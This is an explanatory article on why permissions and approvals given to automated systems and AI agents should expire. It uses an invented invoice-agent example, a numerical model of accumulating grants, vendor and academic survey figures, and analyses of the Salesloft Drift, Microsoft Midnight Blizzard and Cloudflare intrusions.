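# Expiry dates for permissions and approvals given to automated systems

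## What a standing permission is and how it can end

A computer program in an organisation needs permission for almost anything useful it does, such as opening a mailbox, changing a record, sending a message or spending money. People usually give these permissions when they set the program up, and the program acts under them from then on. Many have no end date and continue until someone removes them, even after the task has finished and the person who requested them has changed jobs. An expiry date is the obvious remedy, but it is harder to decide exactly what should expire, and when, for a program than for a passport or a parking permit.

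Leftover permissions were already a problem with simple automation, such as a script that copies files every night. AI agents, programs in which a language model works out the steps of a task and calls other software to carry them out, have made the problem harder. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) explain that an ordinary automated account runs a stable program against predefined resources, while an agent chooses among its tools as it works, and the text it reads along the way can influence its choices. An agent with a leftover permission may therefore do something that nobody had in mind when they granted it, whereas the nightly script would just keep copying files.

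A *grant* is a decision, in any form, that lets a system do something. A *standing grant* stays valid between uses, so the system can use it again without a new decision.

### The invoice agent

In an invented example, a wholesaler sets up an agent to match a backlog of customer payments to invoices, in a project that runs from 1 March to 31 May. The project manager arranges for the agent to read the mailbox where payment notices arrive and to write to the accounting system, so that it can mark invoices as paid.

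The agent can also send reminders to customers who are late, a permission it got more casually. When it drafted a reminder in the first week, the manager read the text, found nothing wrong with it and chose "always allow" in a dialog box. The agent's software stored the choice as a rule, and the agent has sent reminders without asking ever since. Such a rule is called a *remembered approval*.

By the end of May the backlog is gone. In June the manager moves to another department. Nobody switches anything off.

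### Grant, credential and approval

The IT department replaces the agent's key on the first of every month, and might well say so if someone asked in September whether the agent's access was under control. But replacing the key doesn't show that the access is under control.

When the agent sends a request, the accounting system checks the key against its records to confirm that the request comes from the invoice agent's account. It then looks up what that account may do and finds write access. The monthly replacement changes only the key, so every new key leads to the same entry, which has given the account write access since 1 March. On the morning of 1 September, a key that is a few hours old still gives the agent six-month-old write access, although there has been no project for the last three months.

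The key is a *credential*, which a system uses to prove that it may use a grant. Passwords, tokens and certificates are also credentials. Replacing the key is still worth doing because it protects against use by the wrong party. A thief who copied the August key cannot use it in September. But replacing the key does not end a grant that should no longer exist.

In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished authenticating, which is verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, from authorizing, which is giving that party access. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that a valid credential does not by itself establish that an action is still authorized. For example, an agent with authority to buy one item might delegate the job to two other agents, each with a valid permit to buy one.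 Both permits would pass inspection, and the company would end up with two items.

In some designs, the credential itself contains the grant. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a *capability*, an unforgeable ticket that counts as proof of authority for whoever presents it. When the ticket expires, so does the authority in it. Whether the holder can continue to act then depends on how it gets the next ticket. If a server issues one automatically, the server is acting under a standing grant, and an auditor can learn very little from the short life of each ticket.

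The approval of the system as a whole is separate from its grants and credentials. Before 1 March somebody at the wholesaler, say the head of IT, read a description of the agent, considered the risks and agreed that the company could run it. That decision does not itself give the agent access to any mailbox. If the approval covered three months and no software checks it, it can lapse while every grant stays in place. The approval can also stay unchanged while the grants grow. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that somebody approved to read a calendar and that later gains access to email, files or payments without anyone deploying new code. They want such additions to require a fresh approval.

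Writers use the word "approval" for things of different scope. Zhou and Zhang use it for a person's explicit confirmation of one sensitive operation or of a wider grant. A remembered approval applies one such confirmation to all later operations that match it, and a licence covers the whole system.

### The common forms

| Form | In plain words | Grant, credential or approval of the system |
|---|---|---|
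| Service account | An account that belongs to a program and not to a person | An identity to which people attach grants |
| API key | A secret string that a program sends with its requests to another program | Credential |
| OAuth consent | A user's decision to let an application use part of the user's account at another service | Grant |
| Access token | A short-lived string that the application sends with each request under that consent | Credential |
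| Refresh token | A long-lived string that the application exchanges for new access tokens | Credential |
| Cloud role | A named bundle of permissions at a cloud provider, which a program can take on | Grant |
| Remembered approval | A rule that an agent stores when a user chooses "always allow" | Grant |
| Licence to operate | A decision by a regulator or an organisation that a system may run at all | Approval of the system |

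An API key is the crudest of these. Anyone who holds the key can use it, so, as Surapani and colleagues note, the service cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked one. They say that such keys are withdrawn manually and irregularly. Roles, according to IDPro, a professional body for people who manage digital identities, group permissions so that administrators need not assign each one separately to a human or non-human account. This grouping complicates ending a permission, since one role may hold some permissions that a program still needs and others that it does not.

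OAuth, the usual way to connect one online service to another, causes the most confusion about how long a permission lasts. In the wholesaler's case, the manager might sign in at the mail provider, see a page stating that the application wants to read mail, and agree. The provider records the consent and issues an access token and a refresh token. The access token lasts, say, one hour. When it expires, the agent sends the refresh token and receives a new access token without anyone's involvement. An agent that runs around the clock from 1 March to 1 September would use more than 4,000 access tokens, all based on one consent. Somebody who inspected one of them would see a permission that lasts only an hour. The consent also doesn't mention the backlog. Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary OAuth scope such as "read files" does not encode the purpose of the task or specify that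 access ends when the task is complete.

### Four ways to end a grant

The simplest way to end a permission is at a fixed time. On 1 March the administrator enters 31 May as the last day, and the accounting system needs only a clock to apply it. If the project runs over, somebody has to decide again to extend the permission, which is called a *renewal*.

A grant can also end after going unused for a set period, such as sixty days. It is then called *dormant*, even if someone will need it again. This rule requires a record of use, and use is an imperfect measure of whether the company still needs the grant. For example, the invoice agent's access to the mailbox would never become dormant if the agent kept checking for new mail every ten minutes after its project had ended.

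A grant can also end when a particular event occurs, such as somebody closing the project, the manager leaving the department or the supplier replacing the model inside the agent. Surapani and colleagues list triggers that include the completion or cancellation of a task, the removal of a tool, a change of prompt or model, a leaked credential and abnormal patterns of calls. This is hard to set up because the software that records a project's closure has to be connected to the software that holds the grant, and at many companies a different department runs each.

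The last way is *revocation*, in which somebody withdraws the grant. The other three ways, a date, a disuse period and an event, are all forms of *expiry*, because people set the rule in advance and nobody has to act when the time comes. Surapani and colleagues treat their triggers as grounds for revocation, but if software ends the grant without waiting for anyone, the effect is expiry. If the trigger only emails an administrator, the administrator still has to end the grant.

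For revocation to work, somebody has to know that the grant exists, notice that the reason for it has ended, have the right to withdraw it and actually do so. At the wholesaler, the first condition fails in June. The write access is then a *stale grant*, still valid although the reason for it has ended. Once nobody now responsible for the agent knows about it, it is also a *forgotten permission*.

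However a grant ends, its ending affects only what happens afterwards. Zhou and Zhang explain that ending an agent's access to a mailbox blocks future reads, but messages the agent has already copied need separate controls. They add that a request already on its way to another service may still go through unless that service cooperates in cancelling it, and that information that has reached a recipient stays there. A grant's end date therefore matters more than it would if people could undo the grant's effects.

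### If everyone forgets

The main argument for expiry is that people may forget to revoke permissions. Suppose everyone at the wholesaler forgets about the agent after 31 May. If its grants have no end date to make them lapse, the agent can still alter the company's books the following spring. A company with perfect records and attentive managers could do just as well with revocation.

Forgetting to renew a permission can also cause harm, because the lapse can stop work that people still need. If the backlog takes until mid-June, the agent stops on 31 May with two weeks of payments unmatched. Lapsed credentials have caused outages on a larger scale too. A partial lapse could be worse. If the write access ends but the remembered approval does not, the agent can no longer mark invoices as paid but can still send reminders, so customers who paid on time start to receive demands for money. In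 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar difficulty that arises when an owner withdraws access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the file turns out to be sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may cause severe disruption.

The best reason to prefer letting a permission lapse is *fail-safe defaults*, one of the eight design principles in the same paper. Systems should start from no access and define the conditions under which they allow it. If a large system instead starts from access and defines the exceptions, people will fail to think of some of them. A mistake in a mechanism that gives permission also tends to cause a refusal, which people detect quickly, while a mistake in a mechanism that excludes tends to let someone in, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

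Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about how to design access checks, and their principle does not mention end dates. Extending it to time is an analogy, though a close one. A permission without an end date continues until somebody intervenes, while one that expires on 31 May stops then unless somebody decides to renew it. The difference in how easily mistakes are detected also carries over. The stale write access produces no error message or complaint, while a lapse in the middle of the project would bring someone from finance to the IT desk the next morning. This holds less well for work that happens rarely. If a program runs only once a year, when the accounts are closed, people may not discover a lapse until they need the program.

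A fail-safe default can allow exceptions. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a store's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and people inside may use only in an emergency. A permission with an end date similarly needs a quick way to renew it if it expires during work that has to continue.

### Least privilege as a limit on time

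Another of the 1975 principles, *least privilege*, is that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. The principle also implies a time limit, because the privileges are necessary only until the job ends, though people mostly read it as a rule about scope, such as granting read access where reading is enough, or access to one mailbox instead of all of them. The invoice agent has no job from 1 June, so under this principle it should have no privileges from that date.

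The project lasts 92 days. If the grants stand for a full year, the agent holds them for 273 days, about three quarters of the year, without needing any of them. An auditor who checked only the scope of the permissions against the task description would miss this, because each one matches something the agent had to do.

Programmers applied the idea early on to how long a permission lasts. Wikipedia's *Principle of least privilege* identifies the login program in an early version of Unix as probably the oldest example. The program started with the powers of the super-user, the account with the fullest rights on the machine, and dropped them as soon as it no longer needed them. Later definitions of the principle, written for software developers, explicitly limit permissions to the minimum time needed.

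Even a strict check on each request does not make end dates unnecessary. Saltzer and Schroeder called for such checks under the name *complete mediation*, which means that the system should examine every access for authority. The invoice agent would pass every time, because the entry from 1 March is still there. *Zero Trust, Least Privilege, and Just-in-Time Access* (2025) makes the same observation about modern systems, in which software may evaluate a policy afresh at each access while the permissions under the policy remain available indefinitely. *Just-in-time access* adds a time limit. A developer who has to work on a live server gets the extra privileges for that task and for a set period.

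Complete mediation is also relevant to remembered approvals. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be sceptical of any scheme that gains speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the remembered result has to be updated whenever the authority changes. They had machine performance in mind, but coding agents now commonly remember human decisions in much the same way. A manager's "always allow" from the first week of March still applies in September, when the manager works elsewhere.

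The shortest possible period is not necessarily the best one. Surapani and colleagues warn that a token can expire in the middle of a task and force a new authorization without anyone reconstructing what the task was for. Too many such requests tire people out, which leads them to choose broad "remember my approval" grants. If the invoice agent had needed a new permission for every reminder, the manager would have had even more reason to choose "always allow".

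## How permissions pile up, and how many are forgotten

The invoice agent leaves three grants behind when its project ends. A company that sets up a few such programs every month and never reviews the old ones can accumulate hundreds of grants within a few years, most of them for finished work. Security specialists call this *privilege creep*, and they saw it among employees long before companies had AI agents. According to *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025), it happens because granting a new permission is easier than revoking an old one. Revocation is harder for several reasons, including forgetfulness.

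### Why old grants stay in place

People soon complain when an agent lacks a permission it needs, as they would if its access lapsed in the middle of the invoice project, but not when it has more access than it needs. If the wholesaler's administrator gives the agent access to the whole accounting system, including payroll, everything works and nobody calls the IT desk. An administrator who wants to avoid complaints will therefore grant a little more access than requested and leave old permissions in place.

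Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports on a survey of 1,000 US employees, half of them in IT or security and half of them developers. Asked about the credentials that programs use, 38% said their company had suffered outages or delays from problems such as an expired or revoked credential, and 34% said credentials had gone unreplaced or stayed active longer than intended. The 34% is probably too low, because overdue credentials, unlike outages, go unnoticed unless someone looks for them.

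Employers also push for more access. Delinea (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 IT decision-makers for a report in March and found that 90% of organisations press their security teams to loosen controls for AI projects. It also found that 59% lack a workable alternative to standing privileged access for programs and agents. Delinea has a commercial interest in that second finding, because it sells access-control software that offers such an alternative. The report's explanation is that "when security introduces friction, speed frequently wins", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Pressure to adopt AI has led to critical security gaps for enterprises*.

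To clean up old permissions, an administrator needs someone who knows what each one was for, and those people leave or change roles. The wholesaler's accounting system records that the agent's account has write access, but not that the access was for a backlog that ended in May. Only the project manager knew that. In October, Delinea (2026) published a survey of 1,000 senior finance and finance technology leaders in the US and the UK. Only 22% had a single named owner for each application in one system of record. Among those who used AI in critical business applications, "a sizable share" reported agents that kept operating after the person who deployed them had left.

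Agents may have less clear owners than older programs because so many people can create them. Itamar Apelblat, the chief executive of Token Security, says in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* that business users often build agents themselves. They decide what the agent can reach as they set it up, outside the normal access review. In a survey of 228 IT and security professionals described in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 15% were unsure who would be responsible if an agent did something unintended. Tal Baron, the head of another security company, Arrakis, says in Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* that when people stop using an agent, "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it".

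Trial projects are especially easy to forget, since people who lose interest usually stop opening them. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), organisations have paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots. The company, which sells protection for agents, says "many" of these had real access to systems and credentials that nobody cleaned up, but it gives no figure.

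People also leave old permissions in place because they are afraid of breaking something. The manager's successor might find the invoice agent's write access but not know whether the year-end accounts depend on it. If she removes it and something breaks, everyone will know she did it, whereas leaving it will probably have no consequences for her. The risk is greater with shared accounts, where removing one permission could stop several programs at once. In the survey of 228 professionals, 43% said their organisation runs agents under a shared or generic service account.

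The same difficulty exists in program code. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined 789 open-source applications for Amazon's cloud, each made up of one or more small functions. In 88.6% of them, the developers had written a single set of permissions for all the functions. Anyone who wants to remove a permission from such a set has to check every function first.

The obvious way to cut unused access is to block each user from the data stores that the user never opens. According to *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning for Generating Interpretable Cloud Security* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2022), administrators don't do this in practice because individual rules are hard to keep up to date as people change teams. The paper's own tool doesn't edit the existing rules, because the rule language is so complex that changing old entries could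 introduce mistakes. Instead, it adds a second layer of rules and allows access only where both layers agree.

### Inherited and growing powers

Many agents have no account of their own and act with the rights of the employee who starts them. An employee might move from purchasing to the warehouse to finance over several years and keep her old rights at each move. A new agent that she starts just to tidy up a spreadsheet can then use the rights from all three jobs.

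This arrangement seems to be common. Delinea (2026) surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders in eight countries for a September report, and Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?* reports its finding that in half of cases the company lets the agent act with the rights of whoever launched it. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* reports that 68.6% of agents among the company's customers are local agents, which run on an employee's computer with that employee's credentials. In the survey of 228 professionals that the security company Aembit commissioned, 52% said that agents at least occasionally inherit access intended for people or other systems, and 74% said that agents often receive more access than they need (ITPro, *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*).

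Palo Alto Networks (2026) surveyed more than 2,900 cybersecurity decision-makers, and 96% reported that people hold access far beyond what their roles require. This suggests that at almost every company, agents that inherit employees' rights would inherit some excessive access. The survey doesn't show that 96% of employees have too much access, since a respondent could agree after seeing a handful of cases.

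Michael Scott, the security chief at the software company Immuta, thinks agents should not inherit all of their users' permissions. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, he describes how employees often get access for a temporary project and keep it long afterwards. An agent with the same access worries him more, because it may complete a task in ways nobody anticipated when the permission was granted. An employee in finance who once needed the warehouse system has little reason to log in again, but an agent looking for a delivery date might well try it.

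One advantage of inherited rights over a service account is that the agent should lose its access when the employee leaves and the company closes her account. The invoice agent has its own account, so the manager's move doesn't affect its access.

An old grant can also become more powerful without any new decision by the people who gave it. Amazon, for example, maintains ready-made sets of permissions called *managed policies*, and any edit it makes to one applies to everyone who uses it. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021 Amazon accidentally gave the policy for its support service permission to read stored files. The policy should have allowed access only to metadata (information about the files, not their contents). Some old Google API keys also gained powers after they were issued.

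Wildcards have a similar effect. A *wildcard* is a pattern that covers many permissions at once, such as "s3:\*", which stands for every action in Amazon's file storage service. Yeboah-Duako and Datta counted 106 such actions, and if Amazon adds another, a grant written as "s3:\*" years earlier will cover it. Cloud providers sometimes split a broad permission into finer ones, which lets developers of new programs ask for less, but this does little for old grants because updating their policies is laborious and people often neglect it.

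Surapani and colleagues note that an agent's range of possible actions can also grow when the operator of a tool server changes the descriptions of its tools, even if the company running the agent installs nothing. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and other state between tasks, describes *privilege drift*, in which a permission for one purpose silently broadens to cover another. Agents that start afresh for each task avoid this only because their permissions reset in between. The survey found little research on the subject, with authority appearing in 72 of 435 works. Counting grants would miss this kind of growth, because the number of grants stays the same.

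### Accumulation within one task

Permissions can pile up in minutes as well as years. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this by counting the permissions that an agent could use but doesn't need at each step of a task. In its simplest example, an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, and each step needs a different permission.

If the agent receives all three permissions at the start, it has two more than it needs at every step, for a total of six. If it receives each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it, it has no extra permissions at the first step, one at the second and two at the third, for a total of three. If each permission ends with its step, the total is zero.

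Granting permissions later therefore halves the surplus in this example, but it doesn't remove the leftovers. In both cases where the agent keeps its permissions, it can still read the file during the second and third steps and change the setting during the third, although it no longer needs to do either. Those three leftovers disappear only if the permissions end after use.

Yu and colleagues repeated the count for 12 artificial workflows of four to seven steps. The average surplus was 26 when the agent received all the permissions for the task at the start and 13 when it received them one by one. The number of leftovers was 13 in both cases. When the agent had access to everything in the same area of work, such as all the storage operations, the surplus rose to about 117, of which about 91 came from permissions that the task never needed.

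Because the agent in these workflows needs each permission exactly once by design, the figures are a poor guide to how much surplus access exists in real work. They are useful for separating access that is no longer needed from access that was never needed. An expiry date deals with the first kind, but the second calls for a narrower grant from the start.

### A model of the stock

An example with made-up numbers shows how fast grants accumulate over years and what an expiry date changes. Suppose a company makes four new grants a month and needs each for three months. At any time it then needs 4 × 3 = 12 grants.

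Suppose a company issues four grants a month to its automated systems, and each is needed for three months. If nobody ever removes a grant, the company holds 4 × 36 = 144 after 36 months, of which 132 are stale. If every grant instead expires after six months and nobody renews any, the total stops growing at 4 × 6 = 24. Half of those are stale, because each grant lasts three months longer than it is needed.

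Now suppose that a notice goes out before each expiry, and that the people who receive it renew 90% of the grants by reflex, whether or not anyone needs them. Every grant lasts at least six months. Nine in ten last a further six, 81 in a hundred last six more after that, and so on. The average lifetime in months is

6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60.

In the long run, the number of grants held equals the number that arrive each month multiplied by the average number of months that each one lasts. Here that is 4 × 60 = 240, twenty times what the company needs. The stock takes many years to approach 240. After 36 months there have been only six half-year batches of 24 grants, and the older ones have shrunk a little at each expiry, so the company holds

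24 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590) ≈ 112.

| Rule | Held after 36 months | Stale after 36 months | Held in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expiry and no removal | 144 | 132 | Grows without limit |
| Six-month expiry, 95% renewed | 127 | 115 | 480 |
| Six-month expiry, 90% renewed | 112 | 100 | 240 |
| Six-month expiry, 50% renewed | 47 | 35 | 48 |
| Six-month expiry, none renewed | 24 | 12 | 24 |

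After three years, a company that renews 90% of its grants holds only 32 fewer than a company with no expiry dates. Shortening the expiry period from six months to three would halve the number it holds in the long run, from 240 to 120. Keeping the period at six months but renewing only half of the grants would reduce the long-run number to 48. Changes in the renewal rate matter most when the rate is already high, and going from 90% to 95% doubles the long-run number.

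Renewing by reflex also creates more work. Four grants expire each month if none are renewed, but if 90% are renewed, about 40 expire each month in the long run. Somebody then has to handle 36 renewals a month to keep the total number of grants steady.

In this model every renewal is a mistake, because each need ends three months before the first expiry date. Real companies also need some grants for years. Suppose one of the four grants made each month is for permanent work and the other three are still needed for only three months. After three years, about nine grants would expire each month, six for permanent work and three for finished work. A careful reviewer would renew the six and refuse the three, a renewal rate of 67%. The company would hold 54 grants, only nine of them stale. A careless reviewer who renewed the same share at random would cut off some permanent work and renew some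 grants for finished work, so a company can't judge its renewals by the rate alone. Expiry dates remove stale grants only to the extent that reviewers can tell them apart from those still needed.

### Counts by security companies

Most published figures on agents' leftover access come from companies that sell products for finding or removing it. Some of these companies examined their customers' systems, and others ran surveys.

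| Source | Finding | Sample and method |
|---|---|---|
| Arrakis Security, in Help Net Security | 76% of enabled agents had not run in 60 days and 44% had not run in 180; 19% used keys that never expire | Thousands of agents at its customers, over 12 weeks, by date of last recorded run |
| Token Security | 65.4% of chatbots with access to company systems had never been used, and their access was still active | Chatbots found at its customers, number not stated |
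| Delinea | 42% had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ends | Survey of 2,254 IT and security leaders at organisations with 500 or more employees |
| 1Password, in Atwell | 40% of developers give agents access that continues after the task | Online survey of about 500 developers at US firms with 250 or more employees, May to June 2026 |

The Arrakis figures are the most informative because they come from records of what agents did rather than from people's accounts. But an agent that has been dormant for 60 days may still need its permissions. Help Net Security notes that some agents run weekly, monthly or quarterly. An agent that prepares a report every 91 days would count as dormant for the last 31 days of each cycle, so on a random day about a third of such agents would look dormant, even if the company needed them all.

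The 180-day figure is harder to explain by infrequent use, because any agent that runs weekly, monthly or quarterly would have run within that time. An agent that runs once a year would look dormant on about half of all days, so annual work could explain the whole 44% only if almost nine in ten of the agents ran annually, which is hard to believe. A few others might be kept for emergencies, such as restoring a database after a failure. Even so, a large share of the 44% probably had no remaining purpose, though Arrakis's count can't show how large.

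Counting agents that don't run also misses some leftover permissions, because an agent that runs every day, as the invoice agent might, can have some it no longer needs.

Dormant agents can still pose a risk. A request from outside the organisation could still start about a quarter of those in the Arrakis data, because nothing checked who had sent it. The figure of 19% with keys that never expire is about credentials, not grants, and organisations are often slow to replace credentials for other programs too. SANS Institute (2026) reports that 92% of organisations fail to replace programs' credentials every 90 days.

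Token Security's figure concerns chatbots that employees have connected to company systems, such as customer databases or document stores. Since anyone can make one without writing code, many are probably experiments that their creators abandoned the same day. A chatbot that has never been used is in one way better evidence of a stale permission than a dormant agent, because it has no past use to suggest a future need. But Token Security doesn't say how old the chatbots were, and one built yesterday for a project starting next week would also count as never used. The percentage also doesn't measure how much access the unused chatbots have, which could be much less than two thirds of the total if those in use have wider permissions.

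The 42% in Delinea's survey refers to a lack of automatic removal, not to the number of leftover permissions. Employees at a company without automatic removal might still disconnect their tools by hand, and a company that has it might apply it to only some of its tools. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, some organisations revoke permissions on a schedule, some leave credentials active until an audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect. The end of a session also doesn't always mean the work is over, since one task may take several sessions.

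1Password's question came closer to measuring what people do, because it was about developers' own practice and defined persistent access as access that nobody revokes when the task is completed. The 40% corresponds to about 200 people. It doesn't show how many grants each of them had made, or whether the agents would need the access again the next day. The same survey found that 47% of respondents wanted credentials that expire after each task, a result that suits 1Password's commercial interests.

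The survey figures also depend on the respondents' knowledge, which may be unreliable. In research by Cequence Security and Enterprise Management Associates, 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the least access necessary. The rest used broad standing permissions, which some organisations reviewed periodically and others rarely or never reviewed.

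### Counts by researchers

Academic researchers have counted unused cloud permissions held by people and programs, though not by AI agents specifically. Kazdagli and colleagues obtained data from eight commercial organisations, each with 13 to 150 users, counting both people and programs as users. They mapped how permissions connected users, roles, groups and data stores, then compared the map with six to twelve months of activity records.

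Each of the eight organisations permitted between 1.4 and 29.9 times as many connections as it used. Together they permitted 177,423 connections, of which 19,519, or 11%, were in use. One very permissive organisation accounts for two fifths of the permitted connections, and without it the share in use rises to 16%.

The data are old and come from a small group of companies, and the researchers worked for Symmetry Systems, a cloud security company, as well as for universities. A connection needed only once a year could also have looked unused in a six-month record. But the data predate companies' wide use of AI agents, so the surplus permissions were already there for agents to inherit.

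Yeboah-Duako and Datta examined program code instead of activity records. They collected applications from GitHub, a site where developers publish code, and kept those that used a common format for declaring permissions. For each function, they traced the calls to Amazon's services and compared the permissions those calls require with the ones the developers had granted. The median application had nine permissions and needed one, and 47.7% of the applications had more than they needed.

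The average was far higher, at 683 permissions granted for 2.4 needed, because a single wildcard can add hundreds. The median better describes an ordinary application. Reading code can miss calls that become visible only when a program runs, so the researchers treated certain permissions as necessary without a matching call if the function already used the same service in a similar way. Published code may also be written less carefully than the code companies run in production, or more carefully because strangers can read it.

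Their count doesn't measure how long anyone has held a permission. Most of the excess permissions were probably there when the developer wrote the policy, so they belong with the access that Yu and colleagues describe as never required. This limits how much expiry can help. At renewal, a reviewer who checked only that the median application was still running would keep all nine of its permissions.

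### Forgotten permissions

None of these figures measures how many permissions have been forgotten. The nearest evidence is a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which reported that 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their environments. Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The 82% figure doesn't show how many unknown agents each enterprise had, and an agent unknown to the IT department may still be in daily use by, for example, the sales team that built it.

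In Delinea's September survey, only 36% of IT leaders said they could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to a named person who had authorised it. At the remaining organisations, nobody knows who authorised at least some of the access, and there may be nobody who can say if its purpose has ended. Counting forgotten permissions would require someone to go through a company's full list of grants and ask who knows what each one is for. At the wholesaler, the only person who could explain the invoice agent's write access now works in another department.

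## How a forgotten permission causes harm

The invoice agent's leftover write access does no damage while unused. But someone could steal the agent's key and alter the accounts. The agent could misread an old message and mark the wrong invoices as paid. Or the maker of the accounting software could add a refund function and open it to every account with write access, which would let the agent pay out money.

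All three resemble real incidents. In several of the best-known ones, though, an expiry date would not have helped, because people still needed the permission or something else was at fault.

### An outsider obtains an old credential

Drift is a website chatbot owned by the sales-software firm Salesloft. Many companies gave it OAuth consent to connect to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, and Drift then held tokens for each company. According to a Salesloft statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then moved on to Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

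Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder next used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, from about 8 August until at least 18 August. The intruder then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Google, where Larsen and colleagues work, told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, some of which may have lost nothing.

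*Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise* is a public list of statements from 31 companies. Most of them lost business contact details, the text of support requests or both. Customers sometimes paste passwords into support requests, so Workday, which makes personnel software, had to search all of its cases for them.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft sent an alert that day asking customers to reconnect Drift, but did not tell them about the stolen tokens. Some affected companies learned of the theft only between 26 and 28 August, so they did not know in time that they had a reason to revoke the access themselves.

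An expiry date would have taken effect even if nobody knew about the theft, but it would have done little for companies that used Drift every day, because they would have renewed the permission whenever it was due to expire. Short-lived permissions would not have helped much either if the thief acted quickly. If every permission had lasted 30 days, with the end dates spread evenly, and the thief had copied all the tokens in one evening, 29 out of 30 would still have worked the next day. Investigators at Okta, which runs login systems for other companies, told CyberScoop that they suspected a single script had hit all the targets at once. If the thief had waited a month before using the tokens, all of them would have lapsed, although a thief who was still inside Drift's systems could have copied the new ones. Shorter-lived access tokens alone would have made no difference, because the thief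 also had the refresh tokens.

Two of the 31 companies had apparently already stopped using Drift. Zscaler, a security company, stopped in July for unrelated reasons, but its token still worked in August. Zscaler had planned to retire it by the end of that month and told CyberScoop that the delay was deliberate. If the permission had ended when Zscaler stopped using Drift, the thief would have got nothing from the company. SpyCloud, a former Drift customer according to its *Salesloft Drift Incident*, cut off its token only when it heard about the theft. SpyCloud doesn't give the date it left, but ending the permission with its contract would probably have protected it.

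Two out of 31 is about 6%, though the true share of former customers could be higher, since a company has little reason to advertise that it left an old connection open. Even so, most of the permissions in the Drift case were probably not stale. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) concluded that companies should regularly review such connections, which they tend to set up and forget, but also noted that Drift had more access than it needed. Narrower access would have reduced the losses of both current and former customers. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident*, someone tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed. Okta credits a single defensive control, not an expiry date, for stopping the attempt.

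#### Microsoft's test application

Microsoft's case is closer to a forgotten permission. On 12 January 2024 the company detected an attack on its corporate systems by Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft (2024) explains that the group had guessed the password of an old test account that didn't require a second login step. The intruders found an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems and used it to give their own applications access to mailboxes. They got into the email of some of Microsoft's senior leaders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise*. ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* reports that the intruders also reached source code.

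Microsoft doesn't explain why a test application had so much access, or why it still had that access in 2024. Since the company calls the application "legacy", the reason for the access had probably ended. If so, an expiry date would have closed this route, unless somebody had renewed the permission without thinking. The intruders would still have had the test account, but would have needed another way to get from there to the mailboxes.

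Microsoft adds that if the same team set up the test environment today, company policy would ensure it had a second login step. That policy had evidently not been applied to the old environment. An expiry date can help with this problem too, because a system that might otherwise continue under the rules from when it was built has to meet the current rules to be renewed.

#### Cloudflare's unchanged credentials

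Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, had a similar intrusion in November 2023. It started with a break-in at Okta on 18 October, in which thieves obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to replace them all. Staff missed one token and three service accounts because they mistakenly believed these were unused, according to Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*.

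On 15 November an intruder used the token and one of the accounts to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki and its database of software bugs. The account had administrator rights over the bug database. Before Cloudflare shut the intruder out on 24 November, the intruder opened 202 wiki pages and 36 bug reports, copied 76 collections of source code to a server, and may then have sent that code outside the company. The intruder took no customer data.

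The clean-up was far larger than the theft. Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. It also sent equipment from an unopened data centre in Brazil back to the manufacturers. They found nothing wrong with it, but Cloudflare replaced it anyway. The clean-up was the company's highest priority for over a month.

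The permissions themselves may not have been stale, because Prince and colleagues say that the belief that they were unused was wrong. Expiry of the credentials could still have helped. Suppose Cloudflare had automatically replaced each one every 90 days, on dates spread evenly over the period. The intruder entered 28 days after the break-in at Okta, so any one credential had a 28 in 90 chance, about 31%, of having changed by then. The intruder needed both the token and the service account. The chance that at least one of them would have stopped working is therefore

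1 − (62/90)² ≈ 53%.

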